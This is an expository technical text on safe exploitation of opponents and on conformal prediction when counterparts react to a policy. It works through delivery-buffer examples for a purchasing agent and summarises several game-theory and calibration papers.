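Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, found a way to do this without lowering the floor. The agent keeps a running budget k of what the counterpart's errors have given it. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe one version, in which the agent plays safely until k covers the most it could lose by switching to its best response. After each round it updates the budget:

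new k = old k + expected payoff in this round − v.

Suppose the supplier in the inspection game can also cheat in both ways at once. Doing so is a mistake, because either inspection will catch it. The agent then earns 6 if it counts and 3 if it tests, so the safe strategy earns 4 on average instead of 2. The best response is to count every time, but this risks 2, because the worst possible payoff is 0 and the security value is 2.

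In this run, the supplier makes the mistake twice to get the agent to start counting, then switches to faulty parts. The agent keeps expecting the old mistake.

| Round | k before | Agent | Supplier | Expected payoff | k after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Counts with probability 1/3 | Both | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | Always counts | Both | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | Always counts | Faulty | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | Always counts | Faulty | 0 | 2 |
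| 5 | 2 | Always counts | Faulty | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | Counts with probability 1/3 | Faulty | 2 | 0 |

The total is 12, or six times the security value, so the trap gained the supplier nothing. The trap can never gain the supplier anything, because the agent never risks more than k, its total lead over the security value. An agent with a better prediction would have stopped counting after round 3 and kept some of the lead.

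The update has to use the expected payoff, because a lucky draw is not an error by the supplier. Suppose the supplier sends too few parts in round 1 and the agent draws "count", earning 4. If the agent treated the 2 above its expected payoff as a gift and always counted in round 2, the supplier could send faulty parts and the agent would earn nothing that round. If the agent drew "test" in round 1 instead, it would earn 1 and then play safely for 2. Its expected total over the two rounds is 3⅓, below the 4 that the safe strategy secures.

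Some bad play also gives the agent no budget. Constant counting would earn 4 per round against a supplier that *always* sends too few parts. But the safe strategy earns exactly 2 against this supplier, so k stays at zero and the agent can never switch.

Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, get around this by letting the agent lose up to a small fixed amount. Their algorithm mixes the safe strategy with a learning rule that starts with very little weight. Whenever the safe strategy has done badly enough by comparison, the weight doubles and the learning rule restarts. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, the agent's expected total is at most 1 below what the safe strategy would have earned against the same moves, however long the game lasts. Over T rounds, its regret against the best fixed strategy grows no faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so its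 winnings from a supplier with a fixed weakness grow in proportion to T.

The safe strategy must use every action with at least some minimum probability δ, or the agent learns too little about the alternatives. The bound on regret grows with 1/δ. The guarantee can also take a long time to become useful. For the supplier that always sends too few parts, the constants in the proof guarantee a net gain only after roughly 20,000 rounds, which is more than 50 years at one contract a day. The algorithm may well do better than the proof guarantees, but a vendor can promise only what the proof supports.

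### Giving up part of the floor

A company that can't wait for gifts can accept a lower guaranteed payoff in exchange for a higher payoff when its prediction is right. If the agent counts half the time instead of a third, it earns 2.5 against the supplier that always sends too few parts, but only 1.5 in the worst case.

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced the restricted Nash response, a systematic way to make this trade. The agent has a model of its counterpart but trusts the model only with probability p. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the calculation as a game that begins with a coin toss only the counterpart sees. With probability p the counterpart must follow the model, and otherwise it can play as it likes. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is the restricted Nash response. At p = 0 it is an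 ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

Johanson and colleagues prove that the trade is efficient in zero-sum games. If the response's worst case is ε below the security value, no strategy with an equal or better worst case earns more against the model. When the counterpart in the modified game is free to play as it likes, it already holds the response to its worst case, so such a strategy would do at least as well there. If that strategy also earned more against the model, it would earn more in the modified game as a whole, which is impossible because the response is optimal in that game.

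They tested the method in two-player poker, measuring winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A best response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 from it but lost between 305 and 701 to each of seven other programs; a player that folds every hand loses 750. A restricted Nash response, with p set so that the worst-case loss was about 100 in a simplified version of the game, won 582 from A60 and never lost more than 45 to any of the others. A near-equilibrium strategy won only 93 from A60. The models behind these strategies typically came from five million observed hands, and few companies have that much data on a supplier.

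Both approaches need a worst-case calculation, and nobody can compute an exact equilibrium for large games. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure the budget from the worst-case payoff of the agent's existing fixed strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly relaxes the requirement, on the grounds that an approximately computed strategy is already somewhat exploitable before it adapts to anyone.

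Recent work uses the calculation to check whole strategies. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), the agent chooses a response based on observed play and computes that response's exact worst-case loss in the original game before using it. This works only for games small enough to search completely. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies the same limit to exploration, so even a strategy used only to learn about the counterpart has a worst case at most ρ below that of the starting strategy. Because the limit applies to each strategy separately, an agent could lose ρ in every round, so a company would also want to limit the total loss.

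### Whether caution forfeits cooperation

In the buffer game, a ten-day buffer guarantees the agent a payoff of 1 but also gives the supplier a reason to deliver on day ten. The cautious policy therefore causes the late deliveries it was meant to guard against. A two-day buffer would earn the agent 3 from a supplier that pursues its own interest. The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff is to defect forever. *Safe Equilibrium* describes maximin play as too conservative because most counterparts don't set out to cause harm.

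In *Safe Equilibrium* (2022), the agent instead assumes that its counterpart minimizes the agent's payoff with probability ε and otherwise plays a best response. In the buffer game, a two-day buffer then earns 3(1 − ε) on average. This is more than the secure payoff of 1 if the company thinks the chance that the supplier wants to hurt it is below two in three. But ε is an assumption about the supplier, so the result no longer holds against every counterpart.

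An agent can also risk a limited loss by trusting its counterpart and still guarantee itself a minimum payoff. Damer and Gini propose such a method for general-sum games, which balances a prediction of the counterpart's behavior against the possibility that the counterpart will respond to the agent's strategy. A safety margin sets how much the agent may lose in the worst case. In the buffer game, each failed attempt with a two-day buffer earns the company 1 less than the secure payoff. A company that allows 20 failures in 1,000 contracts lowers its guaranteed average from 1 to 0.98, but it earns 3 per contract if the supplier cooperates from the start.

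Whether the supplier cooperates depends on what it knows. If it knows that the agent gives up after 20 failures, it can deliver late 20 times, earn nothing on those contracts, and then earn 3 on each of the remaining 980, for a total of 2,940. It would have earned 1,000 by cooperating throughout. The agent still gets its 0.98 on average. To get more from such a supplier, the company would need a larger budget for failures, a way to hide the limit, or rules that bind the supplier as well.

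## Recalibrating when counterparts respond to a new policy

Limits on the agent's own actions hold however suppliers behave, but they can't guarantee that deliveries arrive within the buffer. To promise that, the company has to assume something about its suppliers. A moderate assumption is that their behavior stays stable while the company keeps its policy and shifts when the policy changes.

Perdomo and colleagues described this case in 2020 with their distribution map. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining it changes nothing. A buffer length is stable in the same sense if it covers 90% of deliveries once suppliers have adjusted to it.

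### Repeating the calibration until the buffer settles

Suppose the suppliers add half a day of delay for every day of buffer. Let the "90% delay" be the number of days that 90% of deliveries stay within. It is 6 days without a buffer and 6 + 0.5b days under a buffer of b days. A company that starts with no buffer, calibrates, adopts the result and calibrates again goes through these lengths:

0 → 6 → 9 → 10.5 → 11.25 → …

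The buffers approach 12 days, because 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 12 and the distance to 12 halves each time. But every buffer along the way is too short. The six-day buffer should have been nine days, and the nine-day buffer ten and a half. The company's coverage therefore stays below 90% throughout, however many records it collects.

If the suppliers add a full day of delay for each day of buffer, the buffer grows to 6, 12, 18 days and so on without end. No other procedure would do better, because covering 90% of deliveries under a buffer of b days takes 6 + b days, which is always longer than b.

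Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, study the same loop for a robot that moves among other robots. It predicts their paths, uses conformal prediction to calculate how far off the predictions may be, and keeps at least that distance. The others react to the wider berth, so the robot collects new runs and recalibrates. Two constants describe the loop. L_CP is the most that the safety distance can change per unit of change in the distribution of paths, and L_MPC is the most that the distribution can change per unit of change in the safety distance. If

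L_MPC · L_CP < 1,

each round brings any two starting distributions closer together by at least that factor (a *contraction*), and the process converges to a single fixed point. In the buying case, the product is 0.5.

The safety guarantee applies only at the fixed point, not in the rounds before it. The theorem gives convergence only in the limit, so in practice the robot stops recalibrating when the safety distance barely changes. Binny and Dixit also smooth the updates by moving only part of the way to each new value. Smoothing can steady a loop that swings back and forth, but it can't help a company whose suppliers add a day or more for each day of buffer.

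The method was tested in simulation, with 200 test runs for two robots. One-time calibration used 1,000 runs, and recalibration spread the same total over four rounds. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal within 30 seconds and there were no collisions. The target was a miss rate of at most 15% with two robots and 10% with three.

| | Two robots: collisions | Misses | Success | Three robots: collisions | Misses | Success |
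|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety distance from conformal prediction | 43% | – | 57% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrating once | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrating | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrating and retraining the predictor | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97% | 0% | 7.1% | 97% |

Calibrating once was far too cautious with two robots, which sometimes blocked each other, and far too optimistic with three robots that all used conformal safety distances. The direction of the error is therefore hard to guess in advance. Recalibrating without retraining slightly exceeded its 10% target with three robots. When Binny and Dixit ran that version for more rounds, the safety distances started to change again, so the apparent fixed point was unstable. A company that stops recalibrating after two similar results could also stop before its results are stable.

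### How strong a response is too strong

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask what any method could achieve at a stable point. They bound the response with a constant L, so that if two prediction rules are a distance d apart, the probability of any event differs by at most L · d between the data the rules produce. They prove that when L ≥ 1, no procedure with finite data can guarantee coverage in every such environment unless it sometimes gives a range that rules nothing out.

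The proof uses a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a delivery is late, and a forecast of its probability. It compares two worlds, one where the true probability is always slightly higher than the forecast and one where it is always slightly lower. Limited data look almost the same in both, but retraining pushes the forecast close to 1 in the first world and close to 0 in the second. A range that excludes either outcome is therefore almost always wrong in one of the two worlds.

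For L < 1, coverage is achievable, but the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². Reaching the same accuracy as at L = 0 takes four times as much data at L = 0.5, about 11 times at 0.7 and 100 times at 0.9. The rule doesn't have to be exactly stable. If it is within ε of the stable rule and the company calibrates it on fresh data, coverage at the stable point falls by at most Lε.

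L measures changes in probability, so it is not the half day per day of buffer in the buying case. Mahrous and Di Pietro also assume that the data respond only to the prediction rule, whereas the suppliers respond to the width of the range, which is the buffer. Their figures show how quickly a strong response raises the required sample size, but the company can't use them to work out its own.

### Adding a margin for the next change

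Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want each new policy to be safe from its first use. In their example of a car and a pedestrian, the car starts with a policy that has a large enough safety radius and collects runs under that policy. Before it changes the policy, it adds a margin for the largest reaction the change could cause in the pedestrian.

The method works as follows:

1. Run the current policy π_old repeatedly and take the conformal quantile q of the prediction errors. This radius would be sufficient if the policy stayed the same.
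2. Bound the reaction. If the dynamics are smooth, there is a constant β such that changing the car's controls by at most d at every moment moves the pedestrian by at most βd at any moment. A change of policy can therefore raise the prediction error by at most β‖π_new − π_old‖.
3. Choose the smallest new radius r_new that satisfies r_new ≥ q + β‖π_new − π_old‖.
4. Use the policy planned with r_new, collect fresh runs and repeat.

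Step 3 is circular, because the new policy depends on the new radius. The car can search for a solution numerically, or use a second constant, L_U, which bounds how much the planned controls change per unit of radius. With κ = β · L_U, the condition becomes r_new ≥ q + κ|r_new − r_old|. For κ < 1, the smallest solution is

r_new = (q + κ r_old)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r_old, and r_new = (q − κ r_old)/(1 − κ) if q > r_old.

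The resulting guarantee holds for each episode, a period under one policy. With confidence at least 1 − δ over the runs collected, the pedestrian stays within the new radius with probability at least 1 − α. If the car can find a plan that avoids every path within that radius, that plan is safe with the same probability.

In the buying case, the policy is the buffer, so κ is 0.5. Suppose the company knows a 20-day buffer is safe. The table assumes the company measures the 90% delay exactly.

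| Buffer in use | 90% delay under this buffer | Next buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | (16 + 10)/1.5 = 17.3 |
| 17.3 | 14.7 | 15.6 |
| 15.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| 14.4 | 13.2 | 13.6 |

Every buffer is at least as long as the 90% delay that follows, so the promise holds at each step as the buffer shrinks toward 12. The longer buffers along the way require extra storage.

Plain recalibration from 20 would give 16, 14 and 13 days, which is faster and also valid. It works because these suppliers deliver earlier when the buffer is shorter. Suppose instead that a shorter buffer leads the company to place more rush orders, which clog the suppliers' depots, so that the 90% delay is 18 − 0.5b. Under the 20-day buffer, the delay is 8 days. Plain recalibration then cuts the buffer to 8 days, but the 90% delay rises to 14. The margin rule gives (8 + 10)/1.5 = 12 days, which is exactly the 90% delay under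 a 12-day buffer. The company needs the margin because it does not know in advance whether a shorter buffer will make deliveries earlier or later.

The car has the second kind of problem, because a smaller radius brings it closer to the pedestrian, who then swerves more. In the simulation, with a 90% target and 1,000 runs per episode, recalibrating without the margin caused coverage to fall to almost zero in the early episodes and then recover. Two simpler rules that never updated their calibration also had coverage near zero, with radii of about 0.54. With the margin, coverage stayed on target while the radius shrank to about 0.78.

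The other simulation had one quadcopter flying among five others. Its radius started at 8 m and fell to 3.8 m after one update and about 1 m after five. Coverage stayed above 90%, and the total reward for progress toward the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.7. There were no collisions under any rule, even without the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had all been trained to avoid collisions, so their behavior changed little when the radius did. This experiment therefore tests the method's efficiency more than its safety.

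The proof guarantees convergence only for κ below 1/3, but the quadcopters converged with a κ of 0.6 and the buying example converges with 0.5. The stricter limit comes from the case where the radius has to grow, because the rule then divides by 1 − κ, which amplifies errors. Safety at each step does not depend on convergence, so a company can stop at any point and keep its current buffer, as long as its suppliers' behavior stays the same.

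### How many contracts each step takes

The table gives the exact 90% delay, but the company has only a batch of records, which may be an unlucky one. To be 95% confident in the batch it collected, the company must choose a more cautious position in the sorted list.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues replace α with α − √(ln(1/δ)/2n). With 1,000 records, a 90% target and δ = 0.05, this selects the 939th smallest error, where the ordinary rule would select the 901st. With fewer than 150 records, the formula gives no finite buffer. An exact binomial calculation gives one with as few as 29 records, and with 99 it selects the 95th smallest delay.

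At one contract a day and 99 contracts per batch, the company needs almost ten months to shorten its buffer from 20 days to 14.4. It can't pool the batches to save time, because deliveries under a 20-day buffer follow a different distribution from deliveries under a 15-day one. The more cautious rank would make each buffer somewhat longer than in the table.

The confidence level also applies to each update separately. To bound the chance that at least one update goes wrong, the company adds up the δ values. With 20 updates at δ = 0.05, the sum is 1, so the bound is uninformative. A company that plans ten updates and wants 95% confidence in all of them can use δ = 0.005 for each, which raises the minimum batch from 29 records to 51.

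### Several agents with margins of their own

A company may run a separate buying agent for each plant, all dealing with the same suppliers. When one plant changes its buffer, the delays at the others change too. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the margin rule to such groups, using teams of robots.

Each class of robots, such as ground vehicles or drones, has its own margin. The new margin for a class must cover its calibrated error plus a sensitivity coefficient times the combined change in all the margins. If no set of margins satisfies this for every class, the robots return to the initial margins, which must be safe in every round. The guarantee again holds after each update. The robots can calculate the quantiles by exchanging messages with their neighbors. If they stop the calculation early, the method uses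 an upper bound, so the guarantee still holds.

Cherenson and Panagou count each mission as one record per class, however many robots take part, because its robots share the same disturbances. The same caution applies to the plants, where ten deliveries from one supplier during one storm are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

In a simulation, six drones carried a load together. The coverage target was 90%, and each update used 500 missions. After five updates, the margin had fallen from 1.5 newtons to 0.16 for light drones but only to 1.48 for heavy ones. Coverage was 99.9% for light drones and 96.1% for heavy ones, compared with 0% for drones without margins. Cherenson and Panagou derived the sensitivity coefficients for this task from the equations of motion, and every change they observed in paired simulations stayed within the resulting bound.

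Coverage also stayed above 90% in the other two tasks, flying in formation around obstacles and tracking a moving target. In the formation task, it fell below the target level without the sensitivity term, and also when each drone calibrated on its own. The coefficients in these two tasks ranged from 1.6 to 11.6, and the paper gives no derivation for them. Large coefficients still allow a margin to shrink, but slowly. In the rule for a single agent, κ = 9.4 would close only about a tenth of the gap between r_old and q at each update.

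### Listing the counterpart's options in advance

With the methods so far, the company deploys a policy and waits to see how counterparts respond. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) instead relies on the company to list what counterparts might do. The method covers manipulation of a prediction's inputs and assumes that the outcome doesn't change.

Suppose the agent predicts delays from the number of free trucks that a supplier reports. In one old record, the supplier reported three trucks, the agent predicted a delay of two days, and the delivery was four days late, an error of two. If the supplier could have claimed five trucks, the agent would have predicted one day, and the error would have been three. The method uses the three. In general, it replaces each past error with the largest error that any listed manipulation could have caused, and then calibrates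 as usual:

S_i = max over Δ in 𝒟 of s(Δ(X_i), Y_i).

Here X_i is the reported information, Y_i the outcome, s the error score and 𝒟 the list of manipulations. If past and future cases are exchangeable before any manipulation, the range covers the outcome with probability at least 1 − α under all the listed manipulations at once. The company needs no new data, and the guarantee holds from the first contract.

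Csillag and colleagues compared it with standard conformal prediction on data about student dropout, spam and online shopping. With a 90% target, their method covered between 87% and 92% of outcomes in 12 settings, and the standard method between 15% and 76%. The higher coverage comes with less informative predictions. In the setting where the standard method reached 15%, the sets of possible labels for an email grew by an average of 1.06 labels. Since there are only two labels, spam and not spam, the larger sets must often contain both. Retraining the underlying model on manipulated data reduced the increase to 0.38.

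The guarantee covers only manipulations on the list. In the experiments, counterparts searched at random for a useful lie, and more search steps represented greater effort. Coverage held when counterparts searched less than the company had planned for, but it could fail when they searched more, unless the company had already planned for a great deal of effort. The method does not apply to suppliers that use up a longer buffer, because they change the delay itself.

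### Controlling the size of the policy change

A company can also limit how far its new policy departs from an old one known to be safe. In *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues do this by reweighting old records. If the new policy takes an action three times as often as the old one in the same circumstances, each record of that action counts three times. They then use the reweighted records to cap this ratio of new to old frequency, so that the agent follows the new policy as closely as the accepted risk allows.

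Suppose the agent used six-day buffers for 90% of contracts, with a 5% miss rate, and two-day buffers for the other 10%, with a 20% miss rate. Its overall miss rate was 6.5%. If it uses two-day buffers for 30% of contracts, reweighting gives a predicted miss rate of 9.5%, which is still below a 10% limit.

This calculation assumes that a two-day buffer leads to 20% misses however often the agent uses it. Prinster and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume a stationary environment, so only the agent's choice of actions changes. This is reasonable for their applications, such as designing molecules. But suppliers that notice the agent using short buffers more often may change their schedules, and then the old records no longer describe their behavior. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) adds that a new policy changes the situations an agent encounters as well as its actions in them.

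*Performative Risk Control* (2025) does allow for data that change in response to the policy. Its method looks for the most aggressive decision threshold that keeps the expected loss within a chosen limit after the data shift in response to that threshold. This suits a company that cares more about the cost of late deliveries than their number.

### Responses that jump

Binny and Dixit, like Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, assume that a small change in policy causes a small change in the data. Binny and Dixit also need the quantile to change smoothly, and argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild conditions. However, a quantile can jump even when the data barely change. Suppose 90 of 100 deliveries are six days late and the other ten are twenty days late. If one of the 90 becomes twenty days late instead, the average delay rises by only 0.14 days, but the 90th smallest delay jumps from six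 days to twenty.

Bargaining inherently involves such jumps. A supplier whose minimum price is 300 euros accepts an offer of 300 but refuses one that is a cent lower. Because an arbitrarily small change in the offer can reverse the supplier's answer, no finite sensitivity constant can bound how much the answer changes relative to the offer.

A large and varied population can smooth out the steps. Mahrous and Di Pietro show this for a bank that lends to everyone above a cutoff credit score. Moving the cutoff changes the decision only for applicants near it, so the shift is limited if no single score has too many applicants. Similarly, if the lowest prices that 1,000 suppliers accept are spread evenly between 250 and 350 euros, raising the offer by one euro changes about 1% of the answers. But if they all run the same negotiating software with a minimum of 300, raising the offer from 299 to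 300 changes every answer. A sensitivity estimate from a varied market can therefore become inaccurate when suppliers adopt the same software.

The car in Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' method also fixes its sequence of controls before each run. A negotiating agent, however, adjusts its next offer to the last reply, so a small early difference can completely change the rest of the negotiation.

### Estimating the sensitivity

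Even when responses are smooth, the company needs a value for κ. A bound calculated from the dynamics can grow exponentially with run length, making the margin too large to be useful. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest trying several policies and using the steepest change between any two of them. Under suitable conditions, this gives a valid upper bound with confidence 1 − δ_β, and the confidence in each update falls by δ_β.

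A company has no simulator for its suppliers, so it would have to try each buffer on real contracts. If it underestimates the slope, the guarantee no longer holds. In the rush-order example, where the true slope is 0.5, a company that assumes 0.2 cuts its buffer from 20 days to (8 + 4)/1.2 = 10 days. The 90% delay is then 13 days, which is longer than the buffer.

### Counterparts that keep learning

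Fresh records help only if they show how suppliers behave after they have adjusted. In the earlier example, suppliers use up half of each extra day of buffer. If the company measures their delays before they have reacted to the 20-day buffer, it finds a 90% delay of 6 days instead of the eventual 16. The margin rule then gives a buffer of (6 + 10)/1.5 = 10.7 days, which is too short because the suppliers' 90% delay under that buffer eventually reaches 11.3 days. Waiting longer before measuring solves this if suppliers eventually stop adjusting. If they never stop learning, their delays don't settle into a stable distribution, and the company may have to update its buffer after every delivery, which controls only the long-run share of misses.

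A supplier can also learn how the company recalibrates. In the buffer game, the supplier earns 2 points when it delivers on day six under a six-day buffer, and 3 when it delivers on day ten under a ten-day buffer. Suppose a single supplier knows that the company will set its next buffer at the 90th smallest of 99 delays. It can deliver ten of the 99 orders on day ten and the rest on day six. It loses 20 points because the ten late deliveries earn nothing, but the next buffer is ten days long, so it earns 99 more points over the next 99 contracts.

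The supplier's delays now depend on the next calibration as well as the current buffer, so no fixed distribution map describes them. More cautious methods make the manipulation more effective. If the company uses the 95th smallest delay to gain confidence, five late deliveries are enough to raise the buffer. If it adds the margin for κ = 0.5, a 90% delay of ten days produces a buffer of (10 − 3)/0.5 = 14 days.

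## Holding a long-run error rate against any sequence of outcomes

If suppliers keep adjusting, the company can correct its buffer after each delivery rather than try to model the next one. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduces a method that widens the predicted range after a miss and narrows it slightly otherwise. This keeps the long-run share of misses near a target for any sequence of outcomes, even if a supplier knows the rule and chooses its delays accordingly.

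### The update and its proof

Suppose every delivery is between 0 and 30 days late, and the company accepts misses on 10% of contracts. Let bₜ be the buffer for contract t, and let mₜ be 1 if the delivery misses the buffer and 0 if it doesn't. After each delivery, the agent sets

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + η(mₜ − α),

where η is the step size and α is the target, 0.1. With a step of one day, a miss adds 0.9 days to the buffer and any other delivery removes 0.1. It takes nine covered deliveries to cancel one miss, so the buffer can stay level only if one delivery in ten misses.

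This version, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) analyze in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, adjusts the buffer directly. Gibbs and Candès adjust the error rate instead and read the buffer off the sorted list of past delays. The proof is nearly the same for both:

1. The buffer always stays between −0.1 and 30.9 days. At 30 days or more, no delivery can miss, so the buffer shrinks. Below zero, every delivery counts as a miss, even a punctual one, so the buffer grows. One update adds at most 0.9 days or removes 0.1.
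2. Add up the updates over T contracts. All the buffers in between cancel, which leaves bₜ₊₁ − b₁ = η(M − αT) at t = T, where M is the number of misses.
3. The left side is at most 31 days in either direction, so with η = 1 the number of misses differs from αT by at most 31.

If the longest possible delay is B, then for any step size η, the miss rate after T contracts is within (B + η)/(ηT) of the target. This bound is 3.1 percentage points after 1,000 contracts. After 100, it is 31 points, which is useless because it allows any miss rate from zero to 41%.

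The proof uses no probabilities, so it holds whatever the supplier knows and however it picks its delays. Suppose the supplier is always 30 days late and the company starts with a six-day buffer. The first 27 deliveries all miss, which takes the buffer past 30 days. After that, only one delivery in ten misses. The miss rate is 34% after 100 contracts and 12.4% after 1,000, and it keeps falling toward 10%. To cause more misses than this, the supplier would have to be more than 30 days late.

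The company therefore has to check its assumption about the longest delay. Gibbs and Candès avoid this assumption by letting the range become infinite when necessary, but a company can't plan with an infinite buffer.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock market volatility, with a 90% coverage target and coverage measured over two-year windows. When the error rate was never adjusted, coverage strayed far from 90%, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage stayed as close to 90% as it would have if each forecast had independently had a 10% chance of missing. The four stocks they plotted were ones on which the fixed version clearly failed, but the adaptive version performed well on all 12 they examined. The stock market did not react to their forecasts, so these results are evidence about how the method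 handles drift, and the company has to rely on the proof for counterparts that do react.

### Choosing the step size

A larger step makes the guarantee useful sooner but makes the buffer less steady. The last column of the table shows the results for a supplier that is always exactly five days late.

| Step | Added after a miss | Removed otherwise | Limit after 100 contracts | Limit after 1,000 contracts | Average buffer for a constant five-day delay |
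|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.9 days | 0.1 days | 31 points | 3.1 points | 5.35 days |
| 5 days | 4.5 days | 0.5 days | 7 points | 0.7 points | 6.75 days |
| 30 days | 27 days | 3 days | 2 points | 0.2 points | 16.5 days |

With a step of 30 days, the buffer for this very predictable supplier cycles from 30 days down to 3 and back. Principato and Stoltz cite a similar drawback that Zaffran and colleagues found for exchangeable data, where the ranges are on average longer than those from split conformal prediction by an amount proportional to the step.

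The proof can start at any contract, so with a constant step the limit applies to every stretch of the run. With a one-day step, the limit still allows all 30 deliveries in a month to miss, but with a five-day step, at most 10 of any 30 consecutive deliveries can miss.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with a constant step, the buffer never settles, even if the delays are independent draws from one distribution. It repeatedly becomes so short that every delivery would miss and so long that none would. They therefore shrink the step over time, for example in proportion to t^(−0.6). The buffer then converges to the correct length for such delays, and the long-run miss rate still converges to the target for any sequence of delays.

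Shrinking the step makes the guarantee much slower to tighten. If the step starts at 30 days and shrinks at this rate, the limit after 1,000 contracts is 12.6 points. By then the step is only about half a day, so the agent reacts slowly if a supplier changes its behavior in the third year. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow the company to raise the step again when conditions seem to have changed, as long as it does so rarely.

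The update also assumes that the agent knows the last result before it signs the next contract, but at one contract a day, many deliveries will still be on their way. If each result arrives 30 contracts late, misses from earlier contracts can keep pushing the buffer up after it has passed 30 days. By the same argument as before, with a step of one day, the limit for 1,000 known results rises from 3.1 to about 5.8 points.

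### Misses on the largest contracts

Suppose every tenth order is worth 500 euros and the others 50. A supplier delivers all the small orders on time and all the large ones 30 days late. Nine punctual deliveries reduce the buffer from 6 days to 5.1, and the miss on the large order raises it back to 6. The miss rate is exactly 10%, as promised, but the late orders account for 53% of the company's spending.

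The company can make the step proportional to what is at stake. Let wₜ be the contract's value divided by 500 euros, so that it is never above 1, and use

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + ηwₜ(mₜ − α).

The buffers cancel as before, and the share of misses *by value* is within (B + η)/(ηW) of the target, where W is the sum of the weights. A missed large order now adds 0.9 days to the buffer, while a punctual small one removes only 0.01, so the buffer grows until it covers the large orders too. However, 1,000 of these contracts have a total weight of only 190, which raises the limit on the gap from 3.1 to 16.3 points. The small orders also get a longer buffer than they need.

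Separate buffers for large and small orders avoid the unnecessary storage, but each buffer must then be adjusted using only its own contracts. For 100 large orders, the limit is again 31 points.

A contract can also belong to several groups at once, such as large orders and overseas orders. Ramalingam and colleagues handle this by making the buffer a sum of parts, one for each group the contract belongs to. After each delivery, the agent updates those parts in the usual way. The error within a group is at most proportional to √(Tk)/Tᵢ, where k is the number of groups and Tᵢ is the number of contracts in that group. Suppose there are 1,000 contracts and two groups, one with all of them and one with the 100 large orders. With a step of 30 days, the constants in the proof limit the error to about 5.8 points for all contracts and 58 points for the large orders.

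In experiments with stock, airfoil and census data, the errors shrank much faster than this, roughly in proportion to one over the number of cases. Ramalingam and colleagues suspect the faster rate holds in general when each case is either fully in a group or not in it, but they have no proof.

### Ranges that cover everything or nothing

The agent can also reach its target with the useless rule described earlier, which here means a 30-day buffer for nine contracts out of ten and an empty range for the tenth. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) calls this "cheating" and rules it out by requiring the right coverage at each threshold level. Among the contracts with a buffer of about six days, about 90% of deliveries should arrive in time, and likewise for every other buffer length. The cheating rule fails because it covers 100% of deliveries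 at one level and none at the other.

*Multivalid* coverage requires this within each group as well. Large and small orders with a six-day buffer then form separate cells, and each cell has to reach 90% coverage.

Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, MVP, keeps a running record of whether each cell has covered too many deliveries or too few. For a new contract, it looks for two neighboring levels, one that has covered too often and one too rarely. It then chooses at random between two buffers on either side of their boundary, such as 5.99 and 6 days. The two buffers are practically the same for the supplier, but the result counts toward the level of the one drawn. A miss would improve one level's record and worsen the other's, and the algorithm sets the probabilities so that these effects cancel on average. If all levels have covered too often, it uses the shortest buffer, and if all have covered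 too rarely, the longest.

This needs two conditions that the simple update doesn't. The supplier must choose its delay before it learns which buffer the agent drew. The delays must also be spread out, because if every delivery is exactly six days late, any buffer covers either all of them or none. Bastani and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the recorded values, which would also help a company that records delays in whole days.

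The guarantee also needs far more data. Two groups and 30 buffer levels make 60 cells, so 1,000 contracts spread evenly would put about 17 in each cell. Even if each delivery had exactly a 10% chance of a miss, the observed miss rate in a cell of that size would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

Bastani and colleagues compared adaptive conformal inference with MVP on stock data sorted by forecast error. Adaptive conformal inference reached its coverage target by predicting the full range on most days, while MVP tracked the rising errors and gave ranges of the right width. In later experiments by Ramalingam and colleagues, their sum of group buffers reached the target for each group faster than MVP, but it does not guarantee coverage at each threshold level.

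### Why low external regret is not enough

The simple update is gradient descent on the weighted loss from the earlier discussion of regret, where each day too short adds 9 to the loss and each day too long adds 1. Low external regret on this loss doesn't guarantee coverage, and the two goals favor different step sizes. The usual regret guarantee is best for a step size proportional to 1/√T and is uninformative for a large constant one, but in Ramalingam and colleagues' experiments, coverage generally converged fastest with the largest step size they tried.

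They construct a sequence in which an agent has no external regret and never covers an outcome. In the buying case, suppose delays alternate between 5 and 30 days and the agent's buffers alternate between 4 and 29. Every delivery arrives one day after the buffer ends, so the loss is 9 per contract. The best fixed buffer is 30 days, which is 25 days too long for every other contract and has an average loss of 12.5. The agent therefore has a lower average loss than any fixed buffer, even though its coverage is zero.

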